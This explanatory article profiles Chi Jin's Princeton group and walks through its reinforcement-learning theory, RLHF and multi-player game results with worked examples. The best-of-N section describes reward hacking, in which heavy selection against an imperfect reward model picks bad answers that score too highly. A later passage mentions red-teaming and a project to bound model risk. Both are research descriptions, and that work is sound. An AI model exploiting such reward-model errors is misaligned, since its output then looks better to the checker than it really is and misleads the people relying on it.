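# Chi Jin's research group at Princeton: students, collaborators and the move from reinforcement learning theory to machine-checked proof

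## Who the students and collaborators are, and what they study

Chi Jin is a machine-learning researcher and associate professor at Princeton University. Jin's group became known for its work on the theory of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards for good outcomes. The group mostly studied how much experience such a system needs before it acts well, alone or against others. Since about 2024, many of its members have turned to language models, and with other Princeton researchers they built Goedel-Prover, a series of models that write mathematical proofs a computer can check.

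Jin studied physics at Peking University, completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Michael I. Jordan in 2019, and joined Princeton the same year. Princeton's profile *Chi Jin* lists two affiliations, the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), the university's initiative for research on language models. Jin announced tenure in October 2025 and began a sabbatical at the AI company OpenAI in January 2026, "working on building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Jin keeps the Princeton post during the sabbatical, and the university still lists Jin as principal investigator on a federal grant for reinforcement learning theory that runs to July 2028.

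People often use "Chi Jin's group" loosely to include both Jin's doctoral students and coauthors who had jobs or advisers elsewhere. Goedel-Prover came out of a collaboration with Sanjeev Arora, who leads a separate group at Princeton. The example of a robot in a maze is enough to explain a few terms that make all these people's work easier to follow.

### The basic notions

A robot starts at the entrance of a maze and has no map. The square it stands on is the state, and each move is an action. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns nothing. An episode is one run, from the entrance until the robot gets out or runs out of moves. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Its value is the average reward per episode, which in this maze is the fraction of runs that end at the exit.

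Finding the best policy is usually too difficult, so theorists settle for a nearly optimal one. They choose an error ε and a small failure probability δ. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

Estimating the value of one fixed policy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes at most 185 episodes, by the textbook bound ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Halving the error to 0.05 raises that to 738, which is still practical for one policy. But a maze with thirty junctions and two ways to turn at each has more than a billion policies, far too many to test one at a time.

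Good algorithms avoid this by reusing experience. Suppose the maze is a row of thirty rooms, each with two doors, one leading onward and the other ending the episode. A robot that picks doors at random gets through about once in a billion episodes. A robot that keeps a record of the bad doors gets through by the 31st episode at the latest, because each failure rules out one door. In real problems the same action can have different results on different occasions, but the theorems show a similar improvement. In the simplest setting, they bound the number of episodes by a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the length of an episode and 1/ε, whereas random trial and error can take exponentially many.

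Such a theorem holds for every maze that meets its assumptions, including the hardest one, and no set of experiments can establish that. But often nobody knows whether a real task meets the assumptions. Sample complexity counts episodes and ignores computing time, so an algorithm can need few episodes and still be impractical to run. The bound can also be far higher than the number of episodes a crude method needs on an ordinary maze. And the theorem takes the reward as given, so if the designer rewarded the wrong behavior, the robot learns that behavior.

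Adding a second robot changes the target. Suppose the first robot runs for one of two exits while the second picks one to guard. The runner can't get past a guard at the right exit, but the left exit is wide, and the runner gets past a guard there half the time. If the runner always goes left, the guard will always stand left, and the runner will escape in only half of the episodes. The runner does better by randomly choosing left two-thirds of the time. If the guard also stands left two-thirds of the time, the runner escapes in two episodes out of three. Neither robot can then gain by changing only its own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. A Markov game is the version with many moves, in which all the players' actions together decide the rewards and the next state.

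### Doctoral students

Qinghua Liu studied what happens when the robot cannot see which square it is on. With Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Csaba Szepesvári, Liu developed Optimistic MLE, an algorithm for learning with this kind of hidden information. According to the Washington University in St. Louis faculty page *Qinghua Liu*, Liu finished the doctorate in 2024, became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, and was due to join the university as an assistant professor in 2025. A later listing places Liu at OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Liu took up the professorship.

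Yuanhao Wang began doctoral study in 2020, according to Wang's *Curriculum Vitae*, after a degree in the special computer science class that Andrew Yao supervises at Tsinghua University. Wang co-authored V-Learning, an algorithm for games with many players, and is first author of a theorem on whether learning from human comparisons is harder than learning from ordinary rewards.

Wang also worked on lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can do better than a certain rate. Many problems, such as large mazes, have too many states to list. With Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade, Wang proved in 2021 that for some of these problems every algorithm needs exponentially many episodes, even if the best achievable score for each action in each state is a weighted sum of a few known measurements and the best action always beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Theorists had hoped that the weighted-sum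 assumption would be enough to make such problems manageable. The result explains why so much of the group's work consists of looking for the right assumption, since a plausible one may not help. Wang's homepage dates from the fifth and final year of the doctorate and doesn't list a next job.

Jin and the statistician Jianqing Fan co-advised Jiawei Ge and Shange Tang, who mainly study out-of-distribution generalization, or how well a system performs when conditions differ from those it was trained in. Ge and Tang were joint first authors of a 2024 paper on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to answers does not. Statisticians often correct for this by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Ge, Tang and their co-authors proved that this correction is unnecessary when the true rule belongs to the family of models being fitted.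 In that case, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable, is already as good as any method can be, up to constant factors. When the true rule is outside the family, this guarantee no longer holds, and reweighting can help.

Ge started at Princeton in 2021 and later joined a large team that built MATH-Perturb, a benchmark that alters mathematics problems to see whether language models still solve them. This extends the same question about changed conditions to a different kind of system. Ge's CV lists nothing after Princeton. Tang received a doctorate in 2026 and is now a researcher at OpenAI.

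Ahmed Khaled, who became Jin's student in January 2022, works on optimization, the mathematics used to train models. Engineers train neural networks by making repeated small corrections, and they must choose the size of each one, called the step size. Steps that are too large make training unstable, and steps that are too small make it slow. With Jin and Konstantin Mishchenko, Khaled designed DoWG, a method that sets the step size from the progress of training so far, without tuning by hand. In 2024, Khaled and Jin followed it with a paper on how well such tuning-free methods can work when the corrections are noisy.

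Zihan Ding applied the group's game theory to two-player Atari games, with deep-learning agents meant to be hard for any opponent to exploit. In November 2025 Jin posted that Ding was going to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Khaled to Google. Jin's post is the only evidence for either move. Khaled's CV, which runs to autumn 2025, lists Princeton last.

Wenzhe Li, who joined in 2023, is the clearest example of a student who came to study reinforcement learning and moved on to language models. Li lists both as current interests, along with multi-agent learning. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned a popular method in which several different language models answer a question and another model merges their answers. Using different models adds diversity, but a weaker model lowers the average quality of the answers being merged. Their alternative,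 Self-MoA, merges repeated answers from one strong model. It reached first place on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for instruction following, in October 2024.

### Co-authors elsewhere

Much of the group's work on games came from people whom Jin did not supervise. Yu Bai is a common name in computer science; Jin's co-author took a doctorate at Stanford in 2019 and worked at Salesforce Research in Palo Alto, according to the bibliographic entry *Yu Bai*. Tiancheng Yu was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The catalogue ML Anthology lists the two on several papers with Jin from 2021 and 2022, including an analysis of self-play (learning a game by playing oneself) with Liu, and an algorithm for games with hidden cards or moves, such as poker, with Song Mei. Yu is also a co-author of V-Learning.

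Yu also had a research programme at MIT. Yi Tian's CV lists two 2021 papers that Yu wrote with Suvrit Sra's group there. Wang co-wrote one of them, on playing a Markov game whose rules the learner does not know. Only two of the V-Learning paper's four authors were Jin's students, and researchers at Princeton, MIT and Salesforce were working on the same questions at the same time, so the common description of V-Learning and its relatives as the work of Jin's students is slightly inaccurate.

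Szepesvári and several colleagues at Google DeepMind form another such cluster. ML Anthology's entry for Qinghua Liu lists papers by Liu, Jin and Szepesvári with DeepMind co-authors such as András György and Tor Lattimore. Liu and Jin both spent time at DeepMind's London office, Jin in the summer of 2024.

### Sanjeev Arora and Princeton Language and Intelligence

Sanjeev Arora, a senior colleague of Jin's, has been at Princeton since 1994 and won major prizes for work on the limits of efficient computation before turning to deep learning. He directs PLI, according to Princeton University's page *Sanjeev Arora*. He has his own students and research agenda, and his group and Jin's are connected through PLI.

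Yong Lin was the main link between them. Lin spent about three years as a machine-learning engineer at Alibaba, earned a doctorate in Tong Zhang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and came to PLI in 2024 as a postdoctoral fellow with Jin, Arora and Danqi Chen, another Princeton professor. Lin led Goedel-Prover there. Lin also wrote papers with Arora without Jin. One of these, which ML Anthology's *Lin, Yong* dates to 2026, is on why language models judge answers poorly when developers use them as implicit reward models. Jin wrote in a November 2025 post that Lin was moving to Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI.

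The Goedel-Prover team always included people from outside Jin's laboratory. The first paper had eleven authors and the second had twenty, with Jin, Arora and Chen on both. Some of the junior members had only a loose tie to Jin. Lyu was an undergraduate at Tsinghua who came to PLI to work on theorem proving under Jin. Jui-Hui Chung is writing a doctorate under Jacob Shapiro on the mathematical physics of topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surface. Jin advises Chung only on theorem proving.

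The partnership has continued since Jin left for OpenAI. Chung's list for 2026 includes a new system, Goedel-Architect, with Arora as last author, the position that machine-learning papers usually reserve for the senior lead. Jin is listed earlier on that paper but is last author on a second 2026 paper about the Goedel prover. Author order is weak evidence of who directed what, but it suggests that by 2026 the project no longer depended on any one professor.

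### Statements on AI safety and risk

The web pages where Jin and the doctoral students describe their work, and Jin's most prominent posts on X, contain no statement about AI safety or risk. Lin, whose work is closer to the subject, lists alignment (making language models helpful, harmless and honest) as one of three research areas, and shared an award in 2024 for a method that teaches models to decline questions they cannot answer.

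Arora has been more explicit, listing the understanding needed for "better and safer AI" as a research aim. Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora* describes a project on measuring risk that the foundation funds. Developers usually probe a model by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Their findings give only a lower bound on the harm the model could do. Arora's project aims to build a framework for estimating an upper bound, starting from theories of how models acquire and combine skills, and of what they can report about the skills a task requires. An upper bound would be far more useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model, but it is much harder to get because it has to cover behaviour that no tester has yet seen.

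Arora's student Sadhika Malladi ran PLI's group meeting and the online Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar. The seminar's topics included privacy, copyright, misinformation, human oversight and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

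## Learning from few trials, with hidden information or human preferences

In the row of thirty rooms, a bad door ended the episode at once, so each failure ruled out one door and the robot's task was easy. Suppose instead that every bad door leads into a second row of rooms that looks exactly like the first but has no exit. The robot then learns only at the end that it went wrong somewhere. Each failure rules out just one of about a billion sequences of doors, so the robot needs more than 500 million episodes for an even chance of getting out. Better record-keeping can't help, because the robot sees the same things in both rows until it reaches the end.

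Theorists call a task of this kind, where the learner sees only observations that depend on a hidden state, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The example shows why no algorithm can learn every POMDP efficiently. With A actions and H steps, some POMDPs require a number of episodes that grows exponentially in H, whatever the algorithm. Yet people play poker well and robots cope with noisy sensors, which suggests that many practical problems are easier. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) looked for an assumption that excludes the hard cases and keeps most of the useful problems.

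### The weakly revealing condition

Suppose there are two hidden states and a light. In state 1 the light is red 60% of the time and otherwise green, and in state 2 it is red 40% of the time. Write these numbers as a matrix with one column per state and one row per observation:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The smallest singular value of a matrix is the smallest factor by which it can scale the length of a vector. Moving from state 2 to state 1 changes the probabilities of the states by (+1, −1) and the probabilities of red and green by (+0.2, −0.2), a change one fifth as large. The smallest singular value here is 0.2. If the light were red half the time in both states, this value would be 0, and the observations would reveal nothing about the state. A POMDP is α-weakly revealing if this value is at least some positive α at every step.

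The singular value condition requires every state to have its own pattern of observations, and it also rules out confusion between mixtures of states. For example, if we add a state 3 in which the light is red 50% of the time, its pattern is unique, but the robot can't distinguish being in state 3 from being in state 1 or 2 with equal probability. The condition therefore always fails when there are more states than observations, so for that case Liu and colleagues apply it to sequences of m observations instead of single ones. Their bound on the number of trials then grows with the number of actions raised to the power m, and they prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

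### Optimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm in the 2022 paper is Optimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation). A model here is a full guess at the task, covering where episodes start, how actions change the hidden state, and what the robot sees in each state. The algorithm begins with all α-weakly revealing models of a given size and repeats four steps.

1. Keep every model whose log-likelihood on the data so far is within a margin β of the best.
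2. Among these, find the model and policy that together promise the highest value.
3. Follow that policy for one episode.
4. Add the observations and actions to the data.

For example, each flash of a light might be red with a fixed but unknown probability. After 100 flashes, 60 of them red, the log-likelihood of a 60% probability is about 2 higher than that of 50%. With a margin of β = 5, both models stay in the set. After 1,000 flashes, 600 of them red, the gap is about 20, so the 50% model is removed. Setting β = 0 gives plain maximum likelihood, which risks discarding the true model because of an unlucky early run. Liu and colleagues set β just large enough to keep the true model in the set with high probability.

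The second step handles exploration. If the most optimistic model is right, the robot earns the reward the model predicted. If it is wrong about something that matters to the policy, new observations will tend to be improbable under it, and the model will eventually drop out. The proof bounds how often the chosen model can be wrong in this way. It has to work backwards from observations to states, which magnifies errors by up to 1/α. That factor is 5 for the 60/40 light and 50 for a 51/49 light.

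The resulting number of episodes is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length and 1/α, and it grows as 1/ε², which is the best possible rate. Liu and colleagues also proved that some polynomial dependence on 1/α is necessary. But polynomial bounds can differ widely in size. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) pointed out that the best upper bound multiplied all these quantities together, while earlier lower bounds were far smaller. The theorem is more useful for separating manageable problems from hopeless ones than for predicting how many episodes a real robot would need.

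Nobody could run the algorithm as written on a problem of realistic size, either. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the model is fully known, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The second step has to do this while searching over models. The user must also supply a value of α, which nobody measures in a real task.

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee well beyond small tables of states. The extended guarantee covers continuous observations, such as a sensor reading with Gaussian noise, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. It also covers predictive state representations, which describe a system by the probabilities of future observations instead of hidden states, and many tasks where the state is visible. The main change to the algorithm is in the third step, where the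 robot may also try extra action sequences to learn more about where the policy has taken it. On the same day, another team released a paper that applied the same algorithm to a similar class of problems, with sharper bounds but without the guarantee for continuous observations.

Optimism of this kind works whenever there is a limit on how often a new situation can expose an error that earlier ones did not. In *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) defined such a limit for problems where the learner sees the state and chooses among candidate value functions, which predict future reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, at each step, some candidate's predictions are nearly consistent with each other in all the earlier situations but clearly inconsistent in the new one. It is low for small tables of states, linear models and many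 nonlinear ones. The definition covers both problems of low Bellman rank and problems of low eluder dimension, two families that overlap only in part. Theorists have since used it for learning from human preferences, as in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025).

### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs instead of scoring them. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argued in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under the usual assumptions, learning from comparisons is mostly no harder than learning from scores, even though comparisons can be worked out from scores and not the reverse.

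They assume that each trajectory, the full record of an episode, has a reward that nobody observes. The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is σ(x), where x is the first trajectory's reward minus the second's and σ is a known increasing curve called the link function. The common choice is the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, a person prefers the first trajectory 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

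Wang and colleagues use the known curve to convert win rates into differences in reward. They let the robot act at random once and keep that trajectory as a fixed baseline. People then compare each new trajectory with the baseline many times. If the new one wins 73% of the time, its reward is about 1 above the baseline's, and if it wins 27% of the time, about 1 below. The baseline's own reward stays unknown, but it shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The final assumption is that the learning algorithm tolerates the small errors in these estimates. Many algorithms already do, and Wang and colleagues give a way to convert the others. An ordinary algorithm can then run on the estimated rewards, with no increase in the number of episodes.

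To avoid asking people about every episode, the method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far and consults people only when those functions differ on a new trajectory. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate the estimates must be, not directly on the number of episodes. It can still be large. In the simplest setting, the bound on comparisons exceeds the bound on episodes whenever there are more state-action pairs than steps in an episode. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons in some cases by building preferences directly into Optimistic MLE.

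### Cyclic preferences and the von Neumann winner

All of this fails if no hidden reward exists. Suppose three people rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can explain these majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A.

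Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, an older idea from voting theory. It is a policy, possibly a random one, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Always answering A doesn't qualify, because C beats it two times out of three. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time is a von Neumann winner. Against A, it wins half the time when it also produces A, a third of the time when it produces B, and two-thirds of the time when it produces C, which averages to one half. By symmetry, the same holds against B and C. Any uneven mixture loses to some other policy more than half the time. For example, one that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each loses to C about 54% of the time.

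The weights can be unequal if the margins differ. If A beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time, the winner gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each.

Wang and colleagues find the winner by making two copies of the task and giving one to each of two players. The first player's reward is the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the second player's, and the von Neumann winner is a Nash equilibrium of this game. When people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen ends up, each player can run an existing algorithm for tasks whose rewards change from episode to episode. When they judge the whole trajectory, a version of Optimistic MLE works, but it has the same computational problem as before.

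If a hidden reward exists and actions have predictable results, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. When results are random, the two can differ. Suppose one policy does slightly better than its rival in 60% of episodes and far worse in the rest. If people always pick the better outcome, that policy wins most comparisons, even though it earns less reward on average.

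Wang and colleagues left open whether a single learner could find the winner without an opponent. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that it can, because the game is symmetric and both players can use the same policy. Their algorithm samples several trajectories from one policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each according to the share of the others it beats. On a simulated control task with cyclic preferences, the algorithm found the right mixture of behaviors, while training on a reward model always settled on a single one. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) set the same target for language models.

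How often cycles occur in real data has to be measured, but checking triples is enough to detect them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, and that any cycle contains a cycle of three. The Bradley-Terry model requires more than the absence of cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. A measured rate of 75% would contradict the model even though the preferences contain no cycle.

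### The link function and the number of comparisons

The assumption of a known link function is easy to overlook, and Wang and colleagues show that the argument needs it. Suppose people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. With the logistic curve, rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 fit these numbers. With another curve, which flattens differently, rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 fit them equally well. Now let the robot choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the better choice depends on the curve, and more comparisons of these outcomes will never settle it. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which makes the certain outcome better in both cases.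 The example works once they are swapped.)

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the assumption and fits the curve together with the policy, requiring only that the curve never decrease. It proves that the policy converges to the right one but doesn't establish how fast. Given the counterexample, any such method needs another source for the missing information, such as a wider range of outcomes or a restricted set of policies.

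Perfectly reliable answers are also a problem. If people always choose the better of two outcomes, their answers show only the order of the outcomes and not the size of the gaps, so the robot can't evaluate a gamble. The method relies on people disagreeing more when the outcomes are close. It also needs repeated answers about the same pair to be independent. One person asked the same question fifty times will probably give the same answer each time, and the average will then be 0% or 100% regardless of the gap. Asking fifty different people avoids this, but the result then measures how many people hold an opinion, not how strongly anyone holds it.

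The most serious practical problem is the number of comparisons, which grows as the inverse square of the smallest slope of the link function. (Wang and colleagues also call this slope α, but it is unrelated to singular values.) For a logistic link, the slope falls from about 0.2 at a reward gap of 1 to about 0.000045 at a gap of 10, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly 19 million.

Much of the problem comes from comparing answers with a fixed baseline. Suppose the baseline has reward 0 and two good answers have rewards 8 and 10. They beat the baseline 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart would take many thousands of comparisons. If they are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the exponential data requirement could be reduced. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in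 *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gave the first algorithm for training language models during data collection that needs an amount of data only polynomial in the range of rewards. It works in stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the baseline for the next, so the baseline improves along with the policy being trained. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this work and still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

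Optimism may matter less in learning from human preferences than in the maze. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner that acts only on its current best estimate has a total shortfall that grows with the number of rounds at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as that of a learner that explores optimistically.

### Best-of-N sampling

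Developers often train a reward model once on comparisons and then use it to choose among a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when the scores are imperfect. Liu was the third of six authors, and Jin was not among them.

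For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the shortfall from an ideal answer is C/N + ε√N, up to constants and a logarithm. Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the language model's answers, and C is the coverage, which measures how much more often an ideal policy would give the good answers than the language model does. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a rare bad answer that the reward model scores too highly.

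With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N = 100, where each is 0.1. At N = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the true quality does deteriorate at this rate, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall in this example is about 0.2, compared with about 0.03 for the best possible method.

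They also give a method that reaches that limit. It is more likely to accept answers with higher scores, but it caps how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the original language model. A rare answer with a mistakenly high score therefore can't dominate the output, however large N is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a similar advantage for cautious selection in a simple Gaussian setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point after which further optimization changes the output without improving its true quality, and proposes ways to find it.

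The experiments favor the cautious method less clearly than the theory does. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, with 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to taking a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The cautious method also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tuned its caution setting but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect the gap was small because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case if N is chosen well. They expect a larger gap when graders also check the reasoning, as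 in a mathematical proof, but did not test this.

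## Learning to play games with many players

The game behind the von Neumann winner has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses. Much of the group's work on games is about what changes when there are more players, or when their interests partly coincide.

A Markov game has m players, S states and episodes of H steps. At each step, all players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. Their combined actions, called the joint action, determine each player's reward (between 0 and 1) and the probabilities of the next state. Each player has a separate reward function, so the definition covers cooperation as well as competition.

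The obvious way to learn such a game is to estimate how good each joint action is in each state. If each player has five actions, every added player multiplies the number of joint actions by five, so two players have 25 and ten have 9,765,625. The best earlier bound for many players was proportional to the number of joint actions.

### V-Learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need to learn about every combination of the players' actions. Each player keeps one value for each state and step, an estimate of the reward still to come, and learns only about its own actions, without needing to see what the others do.

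Each player chooses actions by running a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for every state and step. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Here the payoffs keep shifting because the other players are learning too, so an average of past rewards could be misleading. An adversarial bandit algorithm guarantees a total loss close to that of the best single action in hindsight, even if an opponent sets the losses.

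At the start, all actions are equally likely and every value is as high as the remaining steps allow. Each time a player visits a state, three things happen.

1. The player draws an action from its current probabilities and observes its reward r and the next state, whose value is V.
2. It moves its value for the current state toward r + V + β, where β is a bonus that encourages exploration and shrinks with repeated visits.
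3. It gives the bandit algorithm a loss of (H − r − V)/H for the chosen action, and the algorithm returns new probabilities.

For example, in a 10-step episode, an action that earns 1 and leads to a state worth 4 has a loss of 0.5. On the t-th visit, the new observation gets a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t), which here is 1 on the first visit, 0.55 on the tenth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A plain average would give the hundredth observation a weight of only 0.01. The heavier weight reduces the influence of early visits, which helps because they relied on crude estimates of the value of later states.

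The final strategy is a mixture of the probabilities used throughout training. To play it, a player picks a past episode at random, looks up an earlier visit to the current state, and uses the probabilities from that visit. At the next step, the player repeats the lookup, starting from the episode in which that visit occurred. The player therefore has to store every set of probabilities, so memory use grows with the number of episodes.

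The sample complexity is proportional to H⁵SA/ε², up to logarithms, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The number of players appears only inside a logarithm. With 10 steps, 100 states, ten players with five actions each and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 5 billion episodes, which is still a lot for such a small game, while the earlier bound gives about 10¹⁷. No algorithm can do better than H³SA/ε², so the bound can improve by at most a factor of H², or 100 in this example.

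### Correlated equilibria

In two-player zero-sum games, V-Learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. In other games, finding one is PPAD-complete even when each player moves only once, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Jin and colleagues therefore look for correlated equilibria, in which the players coordinate through a shared random signal. A traffic light is the usual example, since no driver gains by ignoring it while the others obey. In V-Learning, the signal is a random seed that all players receive before they play the final strategy, so that they look up the same past visits. The players don't need to communicate during training.

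There are two versions of this idea. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who has seen its instruction still can't gain by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player can't gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal, but it might gain by disobeying a particular instruction. Jin, in *Beyond Equilibrium Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a game in which the difference matters. Both players receive the same payoff:

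| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Play B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Play C | −4 | −1 | −2 |

C is worse than B whatever the other player does. If the signal tells both players to play A two-thirds of the time and both to play C the rest, each gets an average payoff of 2/3. A player who ignores the signal averages 0 by always playing A, 1/3 by always playing B, and far less by always playing C. Following the signal is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player told to play C would do better by playing B.

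V-Learning finds the coarse kind of equilibrium within the bound above. Finding the stricter kind requires a different bandit algorithm and A times as many episodes. Wang, Dingwen Kong, Bai and Jin later designed an algorithm for one-move games that finds equilibria without such self-defeating actions. It starts from a combination of actions that survives repeated elimination of dominated choices, and it keeps nearly all its probability on actions that also survive.

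Song, Mei and Bai's *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* and Mao and Başar's *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* reached similar results in October 2021, the same month as the many-player paper. Both used algorithms in the style of V-Learning, which Bai, Jin and Yu had introduced for two players in 2020, but their bounds were larger than those in the many-player paper by a factor of H. Song, Mei and Bai also found Nash equilibria in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy.

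### Large state spaces and hidden cards

V-Learning has to visit each state many times, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), each player instead uses d numbers to describe a state and the player's own action, and estimates values as weighted sums of those numbers. It was unclear how to adapt V-Learning's small updates to this setting, so the new algorithm learns in batches. The players replay a random mix of their earlier policies to collect data. Then they work backward from the last step, computing a coarse correlated equilibrium at each step and estimating its value.

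The bound is d⁴H⁶m²A⁵/ε², up to logarithmic factors. It again depends on the number of players, m, but only quadratically. The guarantee requires that a weighted sum can express a player's expected future reward whenever the other players follow simple policies based on such sums. Wang and colleagues showed that requiring this for all policies would leave only games with few states that matter, so the restriction to simple policies is essential. Cui and others independently solved a similar problem, with a bound that grows as 1/ε⁴ but depends less on the number of actions.

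In card games, players can't see the full state. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies two-player zero-sum games of this kind, in which players remember everything they have seen. An information set is a group of situations that look identical to a player, such as those that differ only in the opponent's hand. If the two players have X and Y information sets and A and B actions, respectively, the paper's algorithms need about (XA + YB)/ε² episodes to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The best earlier bound was (X²A + Y²B)/ε², and no algorithm can improve on the new bound by more than logarithmic factors and powers of the episode length.

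The improvement came from balanced exploration. If calling a bet leads to nine later information sets and folding leads to one, the exploring player calls 90% of the time and so explores the larger parts of the game more. But the number of information sets can be enormous, as in full-sized poker.

### Equal share

All these algorithms are designed to find an equilibrium. That is a good goal in a two-player zero-sum game, because a Nash strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value, whatever the opponent does. With three players, a Nash strategy may not provide this guarantee.

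Suppose three players each pick 0 or 1, and a player whose pick differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone, and so is everyone picking 1. But a player trained to pick 0 loses 2 in every round against two players trained to pick 1. Self-play can't prevent this, because it gives no information about which number future opponents will pick.

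*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different goal for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and face the same rules. If n players divide a total payoff of C, a good player should average at least C/n. In a four-player game with one winner, that means winning at least a quarter of the time.

Even this is impossible without assumptions about the opponents. If the payments in the example are reversed, the odd one out collects 1 from each of the others. When one opponent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the learner always matches one of them and pays. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that all opponents use the same strategy, possibly a random one. Copying that strategy earns an equal share on average, because every player is in the same position, and the best response earns at least as much.

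The learner must also adapt, and the opponents must not change too fast. In the original game, suppose two opponents always pick 1. A player who chooses by flipping a coin loses 2 when the coin gives 0 and nothing when it gives 1, an average loss of 1 per round. A player who favors one number, with any fixed probabilities, loses more than that on average against two opponents who always pick the other number.

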